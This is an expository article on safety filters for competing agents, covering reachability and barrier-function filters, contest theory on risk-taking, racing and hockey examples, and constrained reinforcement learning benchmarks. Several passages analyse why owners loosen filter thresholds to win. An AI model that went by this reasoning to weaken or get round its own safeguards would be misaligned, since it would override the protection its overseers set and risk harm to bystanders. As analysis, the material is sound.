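# Safety filters in competitive tasks: what they cost an agent and why their thresholds get loosened

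## Safety filters, risky states and contests

A safety filter checks each action an agent proposes and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. Engineers put such filters on self-driving cars, drones and walking robots, between the controller that chooses actions for the task and the motors that carry them out. A filter is uncontroversial on a robot vacuum cleaner but can be a handicap for a competing agent, because the winner of some contests is the competitor that comes closest to failure without failing.

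To pass a slower rival at a corner, a racing car has to brake later than the rival, turn in alongside with very little space between the cars, and come out ahead. If the safety filter calculates that the gap is too small, it applies the brakes. If this keeps happening, the car finishes undamaged but behind its rival. Its owners can accept that result, build a better filter, or loosen the one they have, and loosening it takes the least work. In *Safety with Agency*, a study of driver assistance in motorsport, Lidard and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI system should discourage a driver from a risky pass on a sharp turn.

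*Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests safety filters on a model of a small racing car, with 1,000 simulated two-lap races per filter. Under a filter that encoded only collision avoidance, the car stayed behind a slower opponent and averaged 1.00 overtakes a race. Under a filter that also encoded getting ahead and staying there, it averaged 9.63 and finished in 97 seconds instead of 111. The first filter was not measurably safer, since 98.2% of its races were free of collisions, compared with 98.0% for the second.

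However, part of the gain comes from the second filter steering the car towards passing. The comparison also includes no unfiltered car, so it does not measure the first filter's *handicap*, the performance an agent loses because a filter is applied to it. Still, for anyone tempted to loosen a filter, it raises the important question of how much of the loss comes from poor design and how much is needed to avoid crashing.

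### Rewards and budgets

A *state* describes the situation at one moment. For the car, it consists of the positions, headings and speeds of both vehicles. An *action* is a choice available to the agent in that state, such as a steering angle and a brake pressure. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The designer gives each step a number, the *reward*, and the agent's *return* is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted. *Reinforcement learning* methods find a high-return policy by trial and error. The agent acts, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process.

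The standard way to add safety is the *constrained* Markov decision process. Each step now carries a cost $c$ as well as a reward $r$, and the designer sets a budget $b$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over possible outcomes. Suppose a collision costs 1 and ends the race, everything else costs 0, and the budget is 0.01. Ignoring discounting, a policy that crashes in one race out of a hundred exactly meets the constraint. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object to this for systems where a single failure is catastrophic, and require a failure probability of zero.

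In a contest, the average in the constraint depends on what the opponent does. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy that keeps to its budget against its training opponents may exceed it against a new one. A budget shapes the policy during training, whereas a filter can act at the moment of decision, whatever policy is in control.

### States that are already lost

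The *failure set* contains the states that the agent must never reach. In racing, *Safety with Agency* puts a car in the failure set when it is off the track or touching another vehicle. The *safe set* contains the states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. (Control theorists often call this the maximal safe set, and use "safe set" for any smaller region in which a policy can keep the system indefinitely.)

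It is tempting to think that every state outside the failure set is safe. A braking car shows why that is wrong. Let the car be $d$ metres from a wall, travelling straight at it at speed $v$, with maximum braking $a$. It stops in $v^2/2a$ metres, so it is in the safe set only if

$$V(d,v)=d-\frac{v^2}{2a}\ \ge 0.$$

A car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 56.25 metres to stop. If it starts braking fully 50 metres from a wall, it will still hit the wall 2.5 seconds later at 10 metres per second, even though the car is undamaged and the road up to the wall is clear when braking begins. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives a similar example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

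When the car is 60 metres from the wall, it is in the safe set with 3.75 metres to spare, but it covers that distance in an eighth of a second. This is a *risky state*, meaning one that is not itself a failure but from which failure is close or has a substantial probability. The smaller the margin $V$, the closer the failure. Its probability depends on the controller. One that always brakes on time has no chance of hitting the wall from 60 metres, while one that reacts a quarter of a second late is certain to hit it. So a state can be both inside the safe set and risky, and contests tend to be decided in such states.

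Speed makes this worse. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) computed the safe set for a small vehicle on a closed track. They found that it shrinks inward from the track's edges as speed rises, since a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn. The safe set is therefore smaller at the high speeds that are most useful in a race.

### How the filters work

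Every filter has a monitor, which assesses the proposed action, and a rule for intervening when the assessment is bad. Most also have a *fallback*, a policy designed only to keep the system safe. The *threshold* is the setting at which the filter intervenes, and it takes a different form in each design.

**Value-based filters** come from reachability analysis, which works out in advance the states from which failure is avoidable. The engineer chooses a margin $g(x)$, negative inside the failure set, and computes for every state the worst margin the system will ever have if it plays as safely as possible:

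$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_u \min_d V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

In this equation, $u$ is the agent's action, $d$ is now a disturbance (wind, modelling error, a rival's move) and $f$ gives the next state. For the braking car, the solution is the formula above. The filter lets an action through if the next state has $V\ge 0$ under the worst disturbance, and otherwise substitutes the fallback. The natural threshold is therefore zero, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that in practice it needs a buffer because sensing and switching take time.

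With exact values, this is a *perfect filter*, which blocks every action that leads out of the safe set and changes no others. But exact values are rarely available. Hsu and colleagues put the limit of the usual grid computation at about six continuous state variables. Beyond that, engineers train neural networks to approximate $V$ and lose the guarantee. The range of disturbances matters just as much. If the model allows the rival any physically possible move, including swerving into the car, hardly any position alongside the rival is in the safe set.

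**Control barrier functions** start to act earlier. They limit how fast the car may use up its margin. With a margin function $h$ that is positive inside the protected region, the filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Using $h=V$ for the car doing 30 metres per second, a strict $\alpha$ of 1 per second makes it start braking 86 metres from the wall. With $\alpha=8$ braking starts at 60 metres, and the value-based filter waits until 56. All three prevent the crash. They differ in how much road they take away from the driver, and someone who wants a faster car will notice that $\alpha$ is one number in a configuration file.

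Stricter is not always safer, though. Jardali, Yin and Liu (2026), in *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control*, tried six fixed values for the share of the remaining margin that a simulated race car may use up in one control step. On the Monza circuit, over 25 episodes per setting:

| Share of margin per step | Episodes without a crash or leaving the track | Overtakes |
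|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (strictest) | 0% | 8 |
| 0.50 | 84% | 150 |
| 0.95 (loosest) | 0% | 16 |

Unlike the loosest setting's failure, the strictest setting's failure is surprising. The likely explanation is that the controller relaxes its constraints whenever it cannot satisfy them all at once, which would happen often under a very strict setting, but this is a guess because the paper does not isolate the cause. The best value varied by track, from 0.15 at Laguna Seca to 0.70 at Indianapolis. With 25 episodes each, the exact ranking deserves little weight, but performance collapsed at both the loosest and strictest settings on all four tracks.

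**Rollout filters**, also called predictive filters, check each action during operation. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback, and allows the action only if the simulated car ends up somewhere known to be safe, such as at rest on the track. The filter's threshold depends on the length of the simulation, the allowance for error and, above all, the choice of fallback. If the fallback is to brake in a straight line, the filter blocks every approach to a bend that is too fast for the car to stop before the outer edge, even though the car could safely steer round it. Blocking actions that were in fact safe is called *conservatism*. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares such designs by the set of states in which each does not intervene.

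A classical **shield** works on a simplified model with finitely many states. Software computes beforehand which actions in each state can never lead to a violation of a written rule, and the shield blocks the rest. This kind of shield has no threshold to adjust, so a designer who wants to give the agent more freedom must rewrite the rule or refine the model. Some other versions assign each action a probability of violation and block those above a threshold.

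Trading desks use **hard limits**, which are cruder. A check before each trade rejects any order that would take a position past a maximum size. A stop-loss closes a position once it has lost a set sum. A value-at-risk limit caps the estimated loss that the desk should exceed on, say, only one day in a hundred. The thresholds are sums of money or numbers of contracts, and none of them is based on computing a safe set. A position can be within every limit and already be impossible to save, like the car at 50 metres, if it is too large to sell before its losses exceed the firm's capital.

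### Three ways a task can require risk

"You cannot win this without taking risks" can mean three different things, and they call for different responses from whoever owns the filter.

Some tasks, such as following a racing line a hand's breadth from the wall, require an agent to come close to failure without accepting any. Many overtakes are also of this kind. *DBF-MA* (2025), a paper on planning overtakes, notes that cars usually pass with a small advantage in acceleration, especially through corners, which leaves little or no room for cautious spacing. These states are risky but lie inside the safe set, so a perfect filter would not intervene. d'Oleire Uquillas, in *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, describes the aim of the *Safety with Agency* filter as letting a driver "skim the edge, but never cross it". When an agent loses this sort of contest because of its filter,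 the fault lies in the filter or in how the policy works with it, and better engineering can in principle recover the loss.

Other tasks require accepting some probability of failure. For example, a car on the last lap might have a 10% chance of winning if it holds its position and a 60% chance if it lunges down the inside, but the lunge brings a 5% chance of a crash. A filter that caps the chance of a crash at 1% blocks the lunge, which lowers the car's chance of winning by 50 percentage points. More accurate estimates would not help, because the 5% estimate was right. The lunge is worth making only if the damage from a crash is less than ten times the value of a win, so whether the filter is set correctly depends on how bad a crash is. In the robot game that Wu and colleagues study, a robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses, and the score includes no further penalty.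 On a real track, a crash can also injure the people in the cars.

Whether a situation is risky or merely close to failure depends on what the other agents are assumed to do. A close pass is safe if the rival is certain to hold its line, but risky if the rival might move across. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that could not guarantee a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Human drivers merge there by assuming that someone will make room, and they are nearly always right. The useful test is whether any policy can complete the task with no chance of failure, under stated assumptions about the other agents.

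Finally, the task may be the very thing the filter forbids. Suppose a language model enters a security competition where the goal is to break into a target computer, but its filter blocks code for breaking into computers. The failure set then includes winning. In many other uses of language models, a filter can change an action slightly to make it safe while still completing the task. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), for example, describes a hypothetical assistant whose filter amends its advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. No slight change can make a break-in acceptable to the filter. A looser threshold would allow the code, but it would also allow the same code to be used against a hospital. The owners instead need a failure set that exempts the competition's machines, and a filter that can reliably tell those machines from others.

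## Why contests reward risk

Many contests award prizes by rank, so the margin between competitors doesn't affect what each one wins. In such a contest, an agent can gain from a risk that lowers its average result.

Take two agents whose final scores differ by an amount that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If one of them expects to lead by $m$ points, and the standard deviation of the difference is $s$, its chance of winning is

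$$P(\text{win})=\Phi(m/s),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. An agent one point behind has $m=-1$. It wins with probability 15.9% when $s=1$ and 30.9% when $s=2$, so doubling the spread nearly doubles its chances without improving its average score at all. It could even afford to get worse. With $s=2$ it could fall to 1.9 points behind on average and still win 17.1% of the time.

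For an agent one point ahead, the same change cuts the chance of winning from 84.1% to 69.1%. A filter that caps variance therefore hurts the trailing agent but not the leader, which would have kept the variance low anyway. The leader also benefits from a filter on its rival, because $s$ depends on the gambles of both. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* also recommends maximising variability from a weak position and minimising it from a strong one in a wider range of contests, though in some of them an intermediate level is best.

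People seem to follow this pattern, at least in the laboratory, where Eriksen and Kvaloy (2012) found that trailing subjects took significantly more risk than front runners, and took more the further behind they were. But contestants can respond to their position only if they know it. *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2016) found in an experiment that the effect of rank-based pay on risk-taking depended critically on what participants knew about their peers. In the model from *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025), overconfidence can also reduce risk-taking, because each player wrongly believes they are the favourite.

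Real filters target bad outcomes rather than limiting variance evenly. In a contest scored only by rank, a crash is no worse than finishing last. If a filter could turn every crash into a safe last place and leave all other outcomes alone, the agent would win as often as before. Real filters handicap the agent because the same late braking sometimes leads to a pass and sometimes to a crash, and the filter must allow or block it before the outcome is known.

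### What a crash has to cost

Suppose a cautious plan wins 20% of races and crashes in 1%, while an attacking plan wins 35% and crashes in 25%. Let a crash cost $C$ wins, on top of the lost race. The cautious plan is worth $0.20-0.01C$ and the attack $0.35-0.25C$, so the attack is better only if

$$C<\frac{0.35-0.20}{0.25-0.01}=0.625.$$

A risky move breaks even when the harm of a crash, measured in wins, equals the extra chance of winning divided by the extra chance of crashing. That ratio was ten for the last-lap lunge described earlier, so the lunge was a far better bet than this attack.

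A filter that limits crashes to 1% blocks the attack and lowers the win rate by 15 percentage points. Whether this is a handicap depends on how the owner weighs crashes against wins. If a crash is as bad as losing half a win, the filter leaves the owner worse off by 0.03 of a win per race, but if a crash is as bad as losing two wins, the filter leaves the owner better off by 0.33. Someone who looks only at the win rate will see the same 15-point loss in both cases.

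The incentive to attack also depends on who bears the damage from a crash. Suppose a crash does damage worth two wins in total, and the attacking team bears a quarter of it and its victims the rest. The team then gains 0.03 of a win per race by attacking, while everyone together loses 0.33. However accurate the filter's predictions are, it is a handicap for this team. Making the team bear more of the damage would change that.

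### Pulling the goalie

Ice hockey offers a cleaner case, because the risky move endangers nobody. A team that is losing may replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, leaving its own net empty. Coaches traditionally do this with about a minute left. Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, calculated when they should do it, using scoring rates from the 2015–16 season of the National Hockey League (NHL):

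| Chance of a goal in ten seconds | Losing team | Leading team |
|---|---|---|
| Both goalkeepers on the ice | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Losing team's goalkeeper off | 1.97% | 4.30% |

Pulling the goalkeeper triples a losing team's scoring rate but multiplies its opponent's by more than six, so the team falls behind by another goal every seven minutes on average. But the league ranks teams by points. A win earns two points and a loss in regular time earns none, and Asness and Brown value a tie at the end of regular time at 1.5. With ten seconds left, a team one goal down raises its chance of a tie from 0.65% to 1.97% by pulling the goalkeeper. If it concedes instead, it gets no points, the same as if it had lost by one goal.

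Earlier in the game conceding does have a cost, because a second goal makes recovery harder. To weigh this, Asness and Brown worked backwards from the final whistle in ten-second steps. With a goal difference of $S$ and $t$ seconds left, pulling the goalkeeper is worth

$$0.9373\,E(S,t-10)+0.0197\,E(S+1,t-10)+0.0430\,E(S-1,t-10),$$

where $E$ is the expected number of points if the team chooses optimally from then on. Keeping the goalkeeper has the same formula with probabilities 0.9870, 0.0065 and 0.0065, and the team picks whichever option is worth more.

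The best time for a hockey team to pull its goalie is with 6:10 left when one goal down, 13:00 when two down and 23:40 when three down, which is still in the second of the three periods. Compared with never pulling, this gains an average of 0.05 points a game, or about four points over an 82-game season. In 2015–16, four extra points could have put either of two more teams into the playoffs. A rule against ever leaving the net empty would work like a safety filter that treats an open goal as a danger, and it would lose the team those 0.05 points a game.

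The model's conclusion that teams should pull the goalie earlier is more reliable than the exact minute it gives, because it assumes two average teams and ignores where the puck is. Most of the earlier studies that Asness and Brown review, several of which used data from a higher-scoring era, put the best time for a team one goal down between one and a half and four minutes before the end. However, even if the extra attacker were 25% less productive than the data suggest, the best time under the model would still be about four minutes before the end. Waiting until the last minute would be justified only if the extra attacker were 60% less productive.

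Asness and Brown suggest that coaches wait because a coach who pulls the goalkeeper early and loses 5–0 gets blamed, while one who loses 2–1 in the usual way does not. They have not tested this explanation. If it is right, this is the reverse of the crash example, because coaches take too little risk for the team's good to avoid blame that the league table doesn't count.

### Tournaments in economic theory

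Economists have written extensively about tournaments, in which pay depends on rank. In Hvide's *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (2002), contestants choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. In the only equilibrium, they take excessive risk and make little effort, because luck makes differences in effort matter less and so everyone can work less hard. Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to the contestant with the most moderate output, though that rule would suit a race poorly.

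Risk also makes a contest worse at identifying the best contestant. *Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000) notes that if contestants can raise their variance without limit, the weakest of $n$ can secure a $1/n$ chance of winning. This matches the formula above, where the trailing agent's chance approaches 50% as $s$ grows. The paper considers this result unsatisfactory because it leaves the winner entirely to chance, so it uses a model in which each contestant either plays safe or gambles on a top score. Suppose half the contestants are strong, and a gamble succeeds 30% of the time for a strong contestant and 20% for a weak one. With two contestants drawn at random, both play safe, and a strong one wins 75% of the time. In a very large field, everyone gambles, and a strong one wins 60% of the time.

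This suggests that a filter on every contestant has a different effect from a filter on only one. A common limit on risk removes some of the luck that weaker agents rely on, so stronger agents have a reason to support it.

Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2022) go further in *Choosing Your Own Luck* and argue that such a limit can make contestants work harder. Hvide's model has no limit on how badly a gamble can turn out, so a contestant could accept a 1% chance of losing 99 points in return for a 99% chance of gaining one. This gamble is fair, meaning that its average gain is zero, and in a rank contest the large loss is no worse than a narrow defeat. Kim and colleagues allow any fair gamble that keeps output above a floor, which they call a stop-loss. If each extra unit of effort is harder to supply than the last and there are enough contestants, a floor at zero produces more effort than a contest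 with no gambling. A suitable higher floor produces the most effort that contestants are willing to supply. However, the contestants in this model are identical, so it does not show how a floor would affect one that starts behind.

The number of rivals matters as well. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, modelled a population that plays in small groups, where only the winner of each group has offspring and the offspring copy its strategy. One might expect gamblers to take over, but in small groups they need not. Compare a sure score of 1 with two gambles that also average 1:

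- The first gamble scores 1.5 two times in three and otherwise 0. It beats the sure score two-thirds of the time.
- The second scores 2.5 one time in three and otherwise 0.25. It loses to the sure score two-thirds of the time.

The second gamble still wins a third of the time against nine rivals that all take the sure score, while an equal share of the wins would be a tenth. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that in large enough groups, the strategy with the best chance of very high scores takes over. An agent therefore has more reason to gamble against many rivals than against one, even if it is not behind.

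### Changing what the contest pays for

The case for risk weakens when more contestants win. According to *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, a riskier performance is better if fewer than half the contestants receive the prize, and a safer one is better if more than half do. For example, in a contest that eliminates only the last of 20 cars, an ordinary car should take less risk.

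Organisers may still prefer a single prize. In *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, Nutz and Zhang (2021) show that an organiser who cares only about the best performance always does best by rewarding only the winner. A risk-averse organiser does better with more equal rewards when the contestants' gambles lose on average.

NASCAR, the American stock-car series, has faced each of these problems. In 2022 Ross Chastain needed to gain places in the last two turns at Martinsville to reach the championship race. He drove into the outside wall and rode along it faster than the rest of the field, passing five cars. With so little of the race left, damage to the car could hardly hurt his chances. NASCAR let the result stand but later said it would forbid the move under an existing safety rule, as NBC Sports reported in *NASCAR outlaws Ross Chastain Martinsville move* (2023).

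In August 2024, Austin Dillon wrecked two rivals on the final lap at Richmond and won. Under the rules of the time, one win earned a driver a place in the playoffs. Dillon said, "you don't hate the player, you hate the game." The damage to the other two cars did not count against him until NASCAR took the playoff place away three days later. According to NBC Sports' *Richard Childress Racing loses final appeal of Richmond penalties* (2024), one of the wrecked drivers and the co-owner of another team estimated that losing the place could cost Dillon's team at least $2 million.

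For the 2026 season, NASCAR began choosing playoff drivers by the points they collect over the whole regular season, although a win is now worth 15 points more than before. In announcing the change, NASCAR (2026) acknowledged that the old rule had sometimes encouraged overly aggressive driving. This matches what the theory predicts, but it is the organiser's judgement and not a measured effect on crashes.

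### When there is another race

Most agents compete more than once, and an agent that wrecks itself today cannot win tomorrow. This is a serious objection to the case for risk. Return to the plan that wins 20% and crashes 1%, and the attack that wins 35% and crashes 25%, and suppose that a crash ends the agent's season but costs nothing else. If $V$ is the number of wins the agent can expect from its remaining races, attacking today is better when

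$$0.35+0.75V>0.20+0.99V,\quad\text{or}\quad V<0.625.$$

The break-even point is the same as before, because a crash now forfeits the agent's future wins. Over an endless season, an agent that always attacks averages 1.4 wins before it crashes, while a cautious one averages 20. A filter that lowers an agent's chance of winning a single contest can therefore increase its total wins when contests repeat.

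But the effect weakens as fewer races remain. With three races left after today's, $V$ is 0.81 and caution is better. With two left, $V$ is 0.61, so the agent should attack in each of the last three races.

The objection also requires the damage to carry over. A hockey team starts its next game at 0–0, and a drone that crashes in simulation starts its next race intact. Investors don't get this reset. Asness and Brown point out that a 5% loss this quarter means 5% less money forever. Even ruin deters an agent only if it is worse than losing. In Dekel and Scotchmer's model, every loser dies out after one round, so a cautious loser fares no better than a reckless one, and large groups still select for risk. $V$ also includes only the agent's own future wins, so repetition gives the agent no reason to avoid a crash that ends a rival's season but not its own.

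## The trade-off between performance and safety in benchmarks

The examples so far compared two plans at a time. A learning agent has far more than two to choose from, and the *trade-off curve* (or performance frontier) describes the best of them. For each budget $b$, it gives the highest return that any policy can achieve without exceeding that budget on average:

$$P(b)=\max_\pi\big\{R(\pi)\ :\ C(\pi)\le b\big\},$$

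where $R(\pi)$ and $C(\pi)$ are the expected return and expected cost of policy $\pi$. This is the constrained Markov decision process, which Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) set out, solved for every budget instead of one.

A policy with a filter on top is itself a policy, so its return and cost place it on the curve or below it. If a stricter threshold moves an agent down along the curve, no engineering can recover the lost return at the new cost. For an agent below the curve, another policy has a higher return at the same cost, and better design or training could find it.

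### The price of a threshold

The curve never falls as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every policy that a smaller one does. It is also concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as the budget grows. If an agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between the best policies for two budgets, its average return and average cost are halfway between those of the two policies. The curve at the halfway budget must therefore be at least as high as that average return. The same argument with a biased coin covers the other budgets in between.

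Suppose a racing car has three driving modes. Careful driving earns a return of 10 with no chance of a crash, brisk driving earns 14 with a 10% chance of a crash in each race, and flat-out driving earns 16 with a 30% chance. The team can also use different modes in different races.

| Budget | Best choice | Return | Gain per extra unit of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Careful in half the races, brisk in half | 12 | 40 |
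| 0.20 | Brisk in half, flat out in half | 15 | 10 |
| 0.40 | Always flat out | 16 | 0 |

The last column gives the slope of the trade-off curve. The slope is $(14-10)/0.1=40$ between careful and brisk driving, and $(16-14)/0.2=10$ between brisk and flat out. Allowing one more crash per hundred races therefore gains 0.4 points under the strict budget but only 0.1 under the looser one. Because the curve is concave, an owner gains at least as much from a small relaxation of a strict threshold as from the same relaxation of a looser one.

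The same number appears if the team charges the car for crashes instead of setting a budget. Let the charge be $\lambda$ points per unit of cost, and let $g(\lambda)$ be the best value of $R(\pi)-\lambda C(\pi)$ over all policies. A policy that keeps to budget $b$ has $R(\pi)\le g(\lambda)+\lambda C(\pi)\le g(\lambda)+\lambda b$, so

$$P(b)\le g(\lambda)+\lambda b\quad\text{for every }\lambda\ge 0.$$

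The distance between $P(b)$ and the lowest of these upper bounds is the *duality gap*. In many optimisation problems it is positive, and no charge then reproduces the effect of the budget. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that here it is zero, provided that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). The proof rests on the concavity of the curve. So for some charge $\lambda^*$, called the Lagrange multiplier, $P(b)=g(\lambda^*)+\lambda^* b$. Applying the bound at any other budget $b'$ gives

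$$P(b')\le P(b)+\lambda^*(b'-b).$$

This is a straight line of slope $\lambda^*$ that touches the curve at $b$ and never passes below it, so the multiplier is the rate at which performance trades against risk at that threshold. In the example, a team that deducts 25 points for a crash prefers brisk driving, which scores $14-2.5=11.5$ after the deduction, compared with 10 for careful driving and 8.5 for flat out. A budget of 0.1 leads to the same choice.

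Two extensions bring the theorem closer to the agents people train. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) shows that for policies with a limited number of parameters, such as neural networks, a rich enough family of policies makes the gap arbitrarily small. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the gap is zero for policies that never randomise, in problems with continuous states and actions. Roughly, a driver can attack from some starting positions and hold back from others instead of flipping a coin to decide.

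Slater's condition fails at a cost budget of exactly zero because no policy can have a negative cost. The Lagrange multiplier can then be infinite, which causes practical problems for algorithms that search for it.

### What the benchmarks contain

Researchers estimate trade-offs like this in simulated tasks that report a cost alongside the reward. OpenAI's Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019, became the model for later benchmarks. In its tasks, a simulated robot drives to a goal or pushes a box to one while avoiding obstacles. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the cost is the number of time steps on which the robot breaks a safety constraint. Earlier work set the limit at 25, or 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode. The next section describes a filter experiment in Safety-Gymnasium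 (2023), which extended Safety Gym with more tasks and robots.

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) has six tasks built on the video game Doom, in which the agent learns from first-person images. The agent earns reward for things such as collecting items or descending a cave, and incurs cost for taking damage, harming bystanders, picking up the wrong items or carrying too much. Each task has its own cost budget and three levels of difficulty.

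Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) moved to industrial planning in *SafeOR-Gym*, whose nine tasks include running power stations, scheduling a chemical plant and managing stock. The cost measures broken constraints, such as switching a generator off too soon after starting it. In several tasks the simulator corrects an impossible action and then penalizes the agent for the correction, so these tasks already include a kind of safety filter. The cost budget is again 25.

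*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these benchmarks, has eight robot tasks with costs based on hazards, speed limits, height limits, forbidden contacts and boundaries. Tomilin and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds for 500 million steps and counted a policy as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25.

HASARD and CRAX use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores the cost, as the reference method. PPOCost multiplies the cost by a fixed weight and subtracts it from the reward. PPOLag raises the weight during training when the policy's cost is above the threshold and lowers it when the cost is below, in effect searching for the weight that keeps the cost at the threshold. PPOPID also adjusts the weight, but uses a controller that damps the swings. Other methods include P3O, which increases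 a penalty while the cost is above the threshold, and FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can change the policy.

No method is best in every case. Across CRAX's 24 combinations of task and level, PPOLag stayed within the budget 96% of the time but had the best safe reward only twice. P3O had the best safe reward eight times but stayed within the budget 71% of the time.

### Where the reward lies

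How much reward an agent loses under a safety budget depends on whether it must enter the hazard to get the reward or can reach it by another route. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) give a simple test for a set of recorded episodes, which takes the best reward among episodes within the cost threshold and subtracts the best reward among episodes at or beyond it. If the result is positive, breaking the limit earned no extra reward in the data, and they found that ordinary algorithms with no safety constraint can then do well while staying safe. If it is negative, an agent that simply pursues reward is likely to break the limit. In the driving example, a budget of 0.2 gives $14-16=-2$. The test is less reliable in very random environments, where a few reckless episodes look safe by luck.

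In CRAX's Point Goal task, a small robot visits a series of goals in an arena with scattered hazards. A robot trained with PPO drives straight through the hazards, while one trained with PPOLag detours around them. At the easiest level, PPO earned a reward of 36.6 with a safety cost of 100.4, and PPOLag earned 34.3 with a safety cost of 24.9. The detours reduced the safety cost by three-quarters and the reward by 6%.

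In Point Circle, the robot earns reward for circling fast at a set distance from the centre. At the hardest level that circle lies outside the permitted area, so no safe route earns the full reward. PPO spent the entire episode out of bounds and earned a reward of 127.5 with a safety cost of 99.4. FOCOPS, the best method that stayed within the cost budget, earned 57.7.

A speed limit has a similar effect on a robot that earns its reward by moving forward. When the limit for a simulated humanoid fell from 1.41 to 0.71 metres per second, the best reward within the budget fell from 2,443 to 903. On the easiest levels of two other tasks, however, PPO stayed under the cost budget of 25 without taking cost into account, so the budget did not reduce its reward.

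The HASARD tasks fall between these cases. The table compares PPO with PPOPID on the easiest level of each task. PPOPID's cost settles close to the task's budget.

| Task | PPO reward (cost) | PPOPID reward (cost) | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precipice Plunge | 243.4 (475.6) | 231.5 (43.9) | 95% |
| Armament Burden | 9.7 (109.3) | 9.0 (49.8) | 93% |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 29.7 (14.3) | 26.5 (5.3) | 89% |
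| Volcanic Venture | 51.6 (172.9) | 45.2 (50.5) | 88% |
| Remedy Rush | 50.8 (52.4) | 38.2 (4.9) | 75% |
| Collateral Damage | 78.6 (41.1) | 43.3 (5.0) | 55% |

In Precipice Plunge, the agent earns reward for reaching the bottom of a cave. PPO jumps and is badly hurt, while PPOPID takes a winding staircase and gets nearly as deep. In Volcanic Venture, the agent collects items on a floor that is 60% lava. Some items lie on the lava, so an agent that must never touch it has to leave them behind.

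Adding a constraint reduces performance most in Collateral Damage, where the agent stands still and fires rockets at moving targets with bystanders nearby. In a one-minute episode, the agent hits about 79 targets and kills 41 bystanders without a constraint, compared with 43 targets and five bystanders with one. The agent can always hold its fire until the bystanders have moved away, but waiting uses up time in which it could have hit another target.

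### Why measured curves are too low

All of these figures come from trained agents, which may be far below the true curve. On most benchmarks this can't be checked directly, because nobody knows the best possible policy. But the true curve never falls and is concave, so if the measured curve falls or isn't concave, some of its points must be below the true one.

Several results break the first rule. At the middle level of Point Goal in CRAX, FOCOPS had a return of 73.3 at a cost of 24.6, while PPO, which has no constraint, had a return of 30.0 at a cost of 97.3. Removing a constraint cannot lower the best possible return, so PPO had learned the task badly. PPO's return is therefore an unreliable estimate of what an unconstrained agent could achieve, though benchmarks often use it as one.

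In another benchmark, HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues tested each task both with the usual budgets and under a stricter rule, where any violation ends the episode or brings a severe penalty. In Precipice Plunge, PPOLag earned a reward of 194 under the stricter rule but only 147 under the ordinary budget, which allowed a cost of about 45. The agent with the ordinary budget could have taken the same route down the cave as the stricter agent. PPOPID earned 232 under the ordinary budget.

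Their sweep of PPOCost, the method with a fixed charge, breaks the second rule. They trained it with four different charges per unit of cost:

| Charge | Remedy Rush reward (cost) | Precipice Plunge reward (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.9 (50.5) | 609.7 (408.4) |
| 0.5 | 57.0 (23.1) | 441.6 (399.1) |
| 1.0 | 18.3 (6.0) | 196.9 (2.3) |
| 2.0 | 0.0 (0.0) | 203.5 (1.2) |

(These runs give different results from the main experiments even at the same charge, so the numbers are comparable only with each other.)

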